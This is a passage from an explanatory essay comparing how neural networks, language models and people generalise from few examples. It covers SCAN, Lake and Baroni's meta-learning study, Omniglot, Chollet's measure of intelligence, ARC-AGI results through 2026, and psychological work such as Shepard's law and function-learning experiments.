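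The random split is the ordinary held-out test, and it is easier than it looks. For example, the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was not in the training data, but each half appeared there 83 times in other commands.

A learner that has the rules should find the two held-out words equally easy. In training, however, LTURN also appeared in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of evidence about how it combines. JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump". The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command. Adding some combinations with "jump" to the training data helped, but the network needed many. It got 38.3 per cent of the remaining combinations right after seeing 8, and 88.4 per cent after seeing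 32.

Even the successes were odd, since one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. It is hard to imagine a person who could translate only the longer command.

Later work has superseded these scores. *Jump to better conclusions* soon objected that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation, and *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) added tests that combined words in new ways, after the network had seen each word in other combinations. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that another type of network, the convolutional network, did better but still made unsystematic errors. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that did much better on the "jump" test because its design separated word order from word meaning.

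### Twenty-five people and a small network

SCAN came with no human scores. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports results for people and a network on the same test. The test uses invented words, so nobody can rely on already knowing what a word like "jump" means. Thirty people took part online, and Lake and Baroni excluded five for failing attention checks.

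Each of the remaining 25 saw 14 instructions with their translations into coloured circles, and then translated 10 new ones with the examples still on the screen. Four of the words stood for colours, for example "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. The other three did something to their neighbours:

- "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" was red, red, red.
- "Blicket" put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" was green, red, green.
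- "Kiki" swapped whatever stood on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red.

To translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug", participants had to work out "wif blicket dax" first and then put the blue circle for "lug" in front, giving blue, green, red, green. They got 80.7 per cent of the new instructions exactly right, and 72.5 per cent of those whose answers were longer than any they had studied. Guessing would be right 2.8 per cent of the time for two-circle answers, and less often for longer ones.

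In about a quarter of the mistakes, people gave one circle for each word, as if every word were a colour. In others, they kept the circles in the same order as the words when "kiki" required a swap. Another 29 people had to guess the meanings of invented instructions without any examples, and 17 of them gave answers that followed both of these habits and also gave every word its own meaning. So people follow rules, but their own preferences sometimes lead them to break the rules.

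The network was a tiny *transformer*, the type behind current language models, with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it by *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. They generated 100,000 small artificial languages, each with four colour words and three function words, and gave the network examples and questions from each. "Dax" could mean red in one language and "repeat twice" in the next, so memorising meanings didn't help, and the network had to infer them from each language's examples. Its parameters stayed fixed during the final test.

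After the most systematic training run, the network answered every question correctly when it gave its single best answer. When it drew answers at random according to their probabilities, it scored 82.4 per cent, close to the human 80.7. Lake and Baroni had deliberately paired a fifth of the training questions with human-like mistakes, a share chosen to match the human error rate, so the closeness of the two scores is less impressive. The stronger result is the comparison with the same type of network trained only on the 14 examples, which got none of the 10 new instructions right in any of ten runs.

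On SCAN's "jump" test, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99.27 per cent to 0.22 per cent. On COGS, a benchmark in which the learner translates English sentences into logical formulas, the error rate on familiar words in new roles fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. Lake and Baroni achieved this by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words such as "jump", "run" and "walk" during training. This teaches the network that these words are interchangeable, which is most of what the earlier networks had failed to learn. The network still got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and on COGS sentences with new structures.

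### Testing the network again

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, later found more failures in the published network when they re-ran it ten times on each of its own 200 validation languages. On the worst language, it got only 41 per cent of answers right, partly because it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times".

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the language from the human experiment and generated 100 new instructions for it. They then varied which words and colours filled each instruction, which should make no difference. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. For one instruction, the network's accuracy was 62 per cent when the colour it had seen only by itself was green, and 16 per cent when that colour was yellow.

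They also changed what "fep" meant. The training languages had contained only rules that produce two to eight circles. The network could learn a word for "repeat three times", though its accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose towards eight, but it couldn't learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". New networks trained without any rules that produce four circles could not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though they had practised shorter and longer rules. These networks failed to interpolate, which many people assume machines do well.

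Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would have no such trouble, and they are probably right about "repeat nine times". But they didn't test anyone, and the 25 people in the original study saw only a few complex instructions. Some of the 100 new ones might confuse people too.

### Does practice answer the challenge?

Lake and Baroni present their study as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted more than systematic behaviour. They wanted an explanation of why no mind understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". On this view, if a network becomes systematic only after 100,000 lessons designed to make it so, being a network doesn't explain why it is systematic, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's point.

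A decent answer is that a computer is only systematic if somebody gives it a suitable program, so the classical explanation also has to account for where the program came from. It might be innate, or it might come from practice that all speakers share. Lake and Baroni mention that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that this ability seems to change a good deal between infancy and preschool. They admit that training on artificial grammars is very different from a child's experience. Still, if ordinary experience gives every child enough practice at combining words, that would explain why every adult can do it.

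The failures outside the practised range count against this answer, at least for the 2023 network. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new language resembles the practice languages, but won't by itself enable a standard network to handle languages unlike them. So the network can recombine parts, but only using kinds of rules it has practised. To find out whether people have a similar limit, we would need a record of what they have practised, which nobody has.

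### What language models add

Language models are a better test of the practice explanation, because nobody designed their training text to teach systematicity. Russin and colleagues suggest that learning to predict varied text is a kind of meta-learning, since the model has to pick up names, topics and patterns from the earlier text in each document.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 58 per cent on the invented-word task, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas. People scored higher, at 80.7 per cent, but GPT-4 did far better than the network trained only on the 14 examples. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already got 99.7 per cent on SCAN's length split with an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002. Their prompts contained 14 examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones and translate those first. When the prompts showed reasoning steps without this breakdown,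 the same model scored about 16 per cent, so its success on long commands depended on people showing it how to divide them up.

In 2025, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues moved the test from words to pictures. They gave models examples of how simple operations, such as shifting or rotating a shape, changed a grid of coloured squares, then tested them on new combinations of those operations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini did clearly worse than a network with only 5.7 million parameters trained with Lake and Baroni's kind of meta-learning. This suggests that practice at the particular type of combination mattered more than size. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

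### Leaks, length and format

A high score can come from test items that the learner has effectively seen before. Lake and Baroni kept the 200 validation languages separate from the 100,000 training languages. But when Woydt and colleagues ignored the arbitrary labels and compared only the rules, they found that 179 of the 200 used a set of function rules that had already appeared in training. The problem is worse for language models, because SCAN has been on the internet since 2017 and their training data may include the commands along with their answers. Inventing new words for each test prevents a model from recalling whole answers, but it doesn't prevent the model from recognising a familiar type of rule.

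A network can score low on a test with long answers partly because it stops too early. On SCAN's length split, Lake and Baroni prevented this by giving the networks the number of actions in the correct answer, and the best network's score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. Stopping too early therefore explained a large part of its failure, although its accuracy still fell as the answers got longer.

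*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This is close to a pure test of productivity, because one short rule solves a tower of any height. The models' accuracy fell to zero on the taller towers. But a tower of *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15, and the models had to write out every move. Alex Lawsen replied that the longest answers didn't fit within the models' output limits, and that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs. Asking for a program avoids the length problem, but the models may have seen one in training, since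 the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

A wrong answer may also come from the way the tester sets or marks the question. One of Goodale and Mascarenhas's instructions had the form "A surround B after B thrice", where A and B are colour words. The intended reading treats "A surround B" as a unit, but "surround" could also apply to everything that follows it, much as "old" in "old men and women" can describe the men alone or both groups. The network gave the intended answer 46 per cent of the time and the answer for the other reading 24 per cent. Some of what looked like a failure to combine parts was therefore a different reading of an ambiguous instruction. Shuffling the study examples raised the share of intended answers to 64 per cent. This effect is harder to attribute to the test, because the examples contain the same information in any order.

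## Measuring learning from few examples and the experience behind it

Lake and Baroni's network learned invented words from 14 examples about as well as people did, but only after training on 100,000 artificial languages. So to compare two learners, we have to account for both the examples in the test and what each had already learned.

*Few-shot learning* means learning a new task or concept from a handful of examples, and *one-shot learning* means learning it from one. In a *zero-shot* test, the learner gets a description of the task but no examples. Ordinary training changes a network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. During *in-context learning*, the weights stay fixed and the model learns from examples in its *prompt*, the text it reads before it answers. Whatever it learns this way is lost when it starts on a new prompt.

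In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. Tom Brown and colleagues tested it on sums with three-digit numbers. It got about 34 per cent right from a description of the task, 66 per cent after one worked example and 80 per cent after 50, with no change to its weights. But its training data included plenty of arithmetic, so the examples may only have indicated which existing ability to use. Unfamiliar symbols make a cleaner test. *Classifying the Unknown* (Simon, Mocaer and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can read characters from outside its training alphabet after a few examples in its context.

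### Learning a character from one drawing

In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) review the standard study of human one-shot learning, which they published in 2015. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Participants saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 drawings from the same alphabet. They were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for someone guessing, and might have done better if they had worked more slowly or been rewarded for accuracy.

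Lake and colleagues also wrote a program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a character as instructions for drawing it. They first trained it on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, including recordings of people's pen strokes, so that it learned how characters are usually put together. Its error rate on new characters was 3.3 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for a simple neural network trained on the same 964 characters.

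Networks later overtook people at this task. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) built a network that compares two drawings part by part and had an error rate of 2.5 per cent. It made no errors when they added the assumption that each of the 20 test drawings showed a different character, though that assumption lets a learner rule out options.

But most people know only one or a few alphabets, so 30 is a lot of practice. Lake and colleagues therefore also provide a version with five. The table gives error rates for both versions, including those of a "prototypical network", a well-known few-shot method that they retrained for the comparison.

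| Learner | After 30 alphabets | After 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | about 4.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same network, with rotated characters added | 1.75% | 4.9% |

BPL does well with five alphabets because Lake and colleagues built knowledge about strokes and drawing into it. For the last row, Polis and Ilin rotated every training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treated each result as a new character. This added only the assumption that a rotated character is a different character, and no facts about handwriting, yet it brought the network close to the human error rate. Built-in assumptions can therefore replace much data, and the error rate alone doesn't show whether a learner relied on assumptions or data.

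Recognition was one of five tasks. A person who has learned a character can also do the other four: break it into strokes, draw new examples of it, invent another that would suit the same alphabet, and invent one from scratch. When judges tried to tell BPL's new examples from human ones, they were right 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. As of 2019, no other program had attempted all five tasks. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) reports that diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, came closer to human one-shot drawing than earlier networks had, though a gap remained. People relied on fewer and more localised features of the original drawing than the models did.

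### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes a way to account for built-in knowledge and practice when measuring intelligence. He separates skill from intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player yet be unable to learn draughts. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a game they know in advance by writing in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner gains new skills, given the knowledge it started with, how much it practised and how far the test differs from the practice.

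Leaving out an average over the different courses of training that a learner might have, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × GD / (P + E)].

To fill in the terms, imagine the shortest computer program that would do a task well enough, and measure its length in bits.

- ω (omega) is the value we place on the task. Chollet would give tasks that don't matter to people a value of zero.
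- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as good enough.
- P stands for *priors*, the share of that shortest program already contained in the learner at the start.
- E stands for *experience*, the relevant new information that the learner receives in training, as a share of the program's length. Information that a slow learner needs to hear twice counts twice.
- GD is *generalisation difficulty*. Take everything the learner started with, and add the shortest program that would have done best in training. GD is the share of the good program that is still missing.

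Suppose the good program is 1,000 bits long, and set ω and θ to 1. A learner starts with 300 of the bits, so P = 0.3, and gets the other 700 from practice, so E = 0.7. The shortest program that solves the practice cases, together with the learner's starting knowledge, still lacks 400 of the bits, so GD = 0.4. The task contributes 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.4 to the learner's score. A slower learner that needs all its practice twice has E = 1.4 and scores 0.4 / 1.7, about 0.24. A program with the complete solution written in has P = 1 and GD = 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs the task.

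Difficulty is measured from the shortest program that fits the practice cases. Simple rules often generalise well, but that program can still fail on new cases. In Chollet's example, a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "numbers above zero are true" fits both. But the next case, −0.1, is also labelled "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A learner that had stored both numbers and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Chollet picked the numbers to suit his point, and if the next case were −0.4, also labelled "true", both methods would fail. Still, the example shows that information with no use in training can matter later.

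Nobody can use the formula to score a person or a model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, and nobody knows everything a brain contains at birth. *On the Measure of Intelligence* offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

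### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each puzzle in the series' first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker has to work out and apply to a new grid. To make the priors as equal as possible, Chollet allowed only ideas that psychologists think people are born with, such as basic notions of number and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

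*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by having a computer try huge numbers of small programs. By 2024 the best contest score was 53.5 per cent, achieved with a method that does few-shot learning by changing a network's weights, briefly retraining the network on each puzzle's examples.

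The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The winning score also rose in the ARC Prize contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

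The Foundation suspects that practice, and not just better learning, played a large part in this. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the codes that ARC puzzles use for those colours, although neither the codes nor the name of the test was in the prompt. A developer can also have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The hidden puzzles would still be new, but they would be close to ones the model had practised. The model's skill would be real, but E in Chollet's formula would be very large.

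Some programs have much less experience behind them. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's program contains no neural network and solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It uses pattern-finders that they wrote by hand, so it has almost no E and a good deal of P. These scores are far below Astra's, but we know fairly well what went into them.

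### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but is not told the rules or the goal. The Foundation made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent, for that level. With 100 moves it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero.

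When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It dropped the games that fewer people finished. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it, for example the third-lowest of five. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester scored about 48 per cent.

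No frontier model reached 1 per cent at launch. These are some of the results on private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores depend heavily on the setup. In the July tests, the standard software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, helped only by a record of past moves and short notes. When the history grew too long, the software also deleted its oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The adapted setup in the table works similarly.

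Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software, or "harness", for the difference. That seems too strong, because the adapted setup gives Astra a better memory of its own reasoning but no hints about the games, and the human testers could also remember their reasoning. Crediting the harness makes more sense when it contains strategies for particular games. The Foundation found that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that developers did not design for the test, provided they report the settings and the cost.

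*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how a contest entry learned during a game. Its agents tried a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then wrote the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses into files to consult later. The entry scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also turned the games into compact sets of logical rules, and that it needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, according to Constantin, so the 96 per cent figure deserves some caution.

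These results are strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in context, using about as few moves as a person. They fit badly with the Foundation's view in March that machine reasoning is tied to the subjects a model already knows. They would be weaker evidence if the developers had trained their models on many imitations of the test games, which outsiders can't rule out.

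The score also leaves out most of Chollet's denominator, because it counts moves during the game but not the training beforehand or the computing between moves. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The games are small, turn-based worlds, each with a definite way to win. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The Foundation plans to focus its next version, ARC-AGI-4, on inventing ideas.

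### Words heard and words read

People and language models have very different amounts of the prior experience that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, at least when it is counted in words. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues recorded American families for whole days and reported in 2017 that young children had about 12,000 adult words spoken near them each day. At that rate, a child would hear about 57 million words by age 13. The BabyLM contest, run by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, uses 100 million as an upper limit for that age. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit.

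Part of this gap comes from the way companies train models. In the main track of the 2023 BabyLM contest, entrants could train on at most 100 million words, and the winning models outscored some that had trained on trillions. But the tests mostly covered grammar and understanding short texts, and none of the winners could hold a conversation the way a 13-year-old can.

Children also take in more than words. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the convex-hull study, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about a byte per second. That comes to roughly 115 trillion bytes. By this count, the child has received more data than Llama 3, whose training text comes to 60 trillion bytes at about four bytes per token.

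But most of those bytes are nearly the same as the ones a moment earlier, and Chollet's E would count only what was new and relevant. Children born blind also learn to talk well, so sight can't be what makes up for the missing trillions of words, though touch and hearing may contribute.

We can test how much a network can learn from what one child sees and hears. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, including Lake, trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and on the speech it recorded. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A fairly ordinary network can therefore learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, though it falls far short of what a two-year-old can do with language.

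Children can also affect what they experience. They pick things up, ask about them and get answers, often from an adult who can see what they are looking at. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in an interview (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*) that having a body "certainly makes learning more efficient", and she attributes human generality more to social life than to individual intelligence. Models get some teaching too, because companies pay people to write good answers and rate the models' replies. A sentence that addresses a particular child's confusion may teach the child as much as thousands of sentences read at random, but there is no agreed way to measure the difference.

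### Did evolution do the pretraining?

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He meant that they need far more data and that it is harder to teach them what we want. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like the first.

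A common reply is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped a baby's brain, whereas a network begins training with random weights. On this view, pretraining gives a model what evolution gave the baby, so it is unfair to count pretraining as part of the model's experience but leave evolution out of the baby's. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called pretraining "crappy evolution" on the same podcast a month earlier.

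Sutskever accepts that evolution explains why people quickly learn to see, hear and move, which our ancestors did for a very long time. He doesn't think it explains why people also quickly learn language, mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for in detail. He infers that people have a better way of learning in general.

The amount of information evolution could have passed on is also limited. Chollet points out that natural selection transfers information slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for long periods. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or less than 0.8 gigabytes. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision. Even if every letter described the brain, the genome could not contain anything like a pretrained network of that size.

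It could contain a good method of learning, though. Such a method might be short to write down and still take hundreds of millions of years to find. If evolution supplied one, that would explain why people learn so much from so little, even though evolution taught them no facts about algebra. Chollet would then make no allowance for the machines, because his discussion of priors says that we should correct for inborn knowledge but not for inborn ways of learning, which are part of the intelligence we want to measure.

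The same rule favours models in a different comparison. Pretraining gives a model both facts and the ability to learn in context. If we don't hold an inborn way of learning against a person, it is hard to see why we should hold this ability against a model. On the adapted setup, Astra needed about as few moves in ARC-AGI-3 as adult testers, who had evolution and decades of life behind them. For games of this kind, Sutskever's claim described the models of March 2026 well, but it no longer fit those of September.

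The claim is better supported when it is about the whole course of learning. No one has trained a model on only as many words as a child encounters and got anything like Astra. Whether this gap between people and models is a difference in kind is a separate question. The reply that pretraining substitutes for evolution explains only part of the gap, because models also use pretraining to learn things no baby is born knowing, such as the capital of France and the rules of algebra. A person learns these at school from far fewer words.

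## Testing how people generalise

People can learn a lot from a few examples. They might judge a new case by its resemblance to old ones, or they might work out a rule and apply it. The two methods often give the same answer for familiar-looking cases, so psychologists have tried to tell them apart by teaching people something small and artificial and then testing them on unfamiliar cases, where the answers often differ.

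### How quickly a lesson fades

If a German shepherd bites you, you may feel nervous around other large dogs but stay calm near a neighbour's chihuahua, to take an example from Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how such responses fade as cases become less alike. In its simplest form it is

*g*(*d*) = e<sup>−*kd*</sup>,

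where *g* is the strength of generalisation from one case to another, *d* is the distance between them in a "psychological space", and *k* sets the speed of the fading. If the response falls to a half at a distance of one unit, it falls to a quarter at two units and an eighth at three.

To build a psychological space, researchers ask people how similar pairs of items are, or count how often people confuse them. A computer then arranges the items as points, with more similar pairs closer together. Shepard's version of this method assumes that similarity falls with distance but doesn't assume a particular curve, so it doesn't guarantee an exponential one. Psychological distance can also differ from physical distance. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) give the example of musical pitch, where people generalise readily between notes an octave apart. A spiral staircase with those notes directly above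 one another represents pitch better than a straight line does.

Shepard and Kannappan explain in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (1990) that Shepard derived the law by assuming that the first case belongs to a region of cases with the same consequence, but that the learner doesn't know the region's position, size or shape. Suppose a bird has eaten one good berry, and good berries occupy a stretch of the colour scale that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 units long and equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry. If the stretch is 3 units long, another berry one unit away is inside it with probability 1 − 1/3, or two in three. Averaging over the four lengths gives a probability of 48 per cent at one unit, 21 per cent at two, 6 per cent at three and zero at four. Other assumptions about size change the numbers, but the curve still tends to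 fall steeply at first and then flatten.

Early tests of the law used small sets of simple things such as colours and Morse code signals. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They analysed 214,200 existing similarity ratings and collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people, who were asked, for example, how likely one animal was to have an invented enzyme if another had it. For the similarity of vegetables, the best-fitting curve was 1.005e<sup>−3.08*d*</sup> + 0.032, where *d* is distance. On this curve, similarity falls from about 0.50 at a distance of 0.25 to about 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.08 at 1.

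The exponential curve fitted better than a straight line for all three categories and both kinds of judgment, but a quadratic curve fitted nearly as well. The evidence is stronger for a steep-then-flat shape than for the exact formula. All the participants lived in the United States. But *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (Cheng, 2000) found the same pattern when bees searched for food at various distances and directions from a landmark. If the law holds for bees as well as people, it can't be what distinguishes human generalisation from that of other animals.

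Shepard's formula covers one old case and one new one. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended the theory to several examples in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001). Their learner considers many hypotheses about which cases belong together. If somebody picks *n* examples at random from a hypothesis that covers *m* cases, the probability of those examples is (1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, each further example therefore favours the one that covers fewer cases.

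Suppose a friend has a secret rule about the numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 16 as a random example. "Even numbers" covers 50 numbers and "powers of two" covers seven, so the example favours powers of two by about 7 to 1. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio rises to about 2,600 to 1. Many hypotheses remain plausible after one example, and averaging over them makes generalisation fade gradually, as in Shepard's work. After these four examples, a single hypothesis dominates and the learner acts much as if following a rule.

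Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) point out in *Unifying Principles of Generalization* that the calculation assumes somebody chose the examples from inside the category. If the numbers had come up by chance and the friend had only said whether each one fitted, the size of the hypotheses would make no difference.

### Stored examples and rules

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people classify things by similarity or by rules. In *exemplar* theories, people store the examples they have met and compare each new case with them. In rule theories, people learn a rule that marks a category's boundary, such as "food pressed between two pieces of bread" for a sandwich. Wu and colleagues use this example to show the weaknesses of both. The rule immediately covers a grilled cheese sandwich but excludes an open sandwich. Similarity is more flexible, but Goodman, the inventor of "grue", complained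 that two things can be similar in endlessly many ways.

To separate the two, researchers can test people on cases that look unlike any training example but clearly fall on one side of the boundary. Taylor and colleagues describe one such experiment, which Casale and colleagues published in 2012. People learned to sort lines of different lengths and slopes into two groups, and then had to sort lines from a range they had not practised. They could sort the new lines when the rule used only one feature and was easy to put into words, but not when it combined length and slope in a way that is hard to describe, even though the same boundary still applied. Other researchers later found similar failures in macaques and pigeons.

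Infants seem able to use abstract patterns too. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds who had heard syllables in the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", recognised the pattern in new syllables such as "wo fe wo". The new syllables sounded different from the old ones, so resemblance between syllables can't explain the result.

Looking for rules can also make people generalise worse. Thalmann and Schulz describe a 2014 study in which Vermaercke and colleagues taught people and rats two ways to sort pictures, one based on a single feature and the other on a combination of two. Both species learned both tasks about equally well. When shown new pictures, the rats did roughly as well as they had on the old ones in both tasks. People did so only in the single-feature task, and their accuracy fell substantially in the two-feature task. A plausible explanation is that they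 kept looking for a simple rule where there wasn't one. In other experiments, people began with a simple rule and gradually relied more on stored examples as they saw the same examples repeatedly. Most psychologists now accept that people use both rules and stored examples.

### Extending a curve

*Function learning* experiments ask people to predict a quantity instead of a category, much like the clerk with the spring, so they can test interpolation and extrapolation separately. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to predict how much arousal various doses of an unnamed substance would cause. The dose appeared as a bar on a scale from 0 to 100, and the student answered by filling in a second bar on a scale from 0 to 250. In 200 training trials, the students predicted the effects of doses between 30 and 70 and saw the right answer after each prediction.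 They then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 inside the practised range, 15 below it and 15 above.

Each student learned one of three relationships: a straight line, a curve that rose more and more slowly, or an arch. By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 units out of 250. For new doses inside the practised range it was 3.2, so students interpolated almost as accurately as they recalled the doses they had practised.

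Outside that range, most students gave answers far beyond any they had learned, but their errors were consistent. The formula for the arch was *y* = 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12, so the lowest correct answer in training was about 177. At doses of 1 and 99, the correct answer was about 10, but the students who extended the arch at both ends averaged about 63 and 81.

Those answers are close to what a straight line would give. At the edge of the practised range, the arch falls by about 3.3 units for each unit of dose. Continuing at that slope for another 29 units of dose gives an answer of about 80. DeLosh and colleagues based a model called EXAM on this idea. It stores the training examples, finds the one most like the new dose and draws a straight line using that example's neighbours. EXAM matched the students' pattern of errors better than the other three models they tested, which used only similarity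 or only one overall formula.

Students who had practised on a straight line also gave answers that were too low at both ends, although they had been accurate in the middle. These errors are hard to explain if the students had simply learned the line's formula. EXAM could produce them if the examples at the edges were learned less well than the rest, though it matched the students' errors less closely at the low end.

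Of the 36 students who learned the arch, 29 extended it beyond both ends of the practised range, five extended it only at the low end, and two didn't extend it at all. Those two repeated answers from training, as a learner relying only on stored examples would. A test inside the practised range would not have revealed these differences between students.

People's prior beliefs about a relationship also affected their guesses. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* (Byun, 1995) found that people tended to fall back on these beliefs when they extrapolated, even if they had learned the training examples very well.

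### Predicting in a direction nobody has shown

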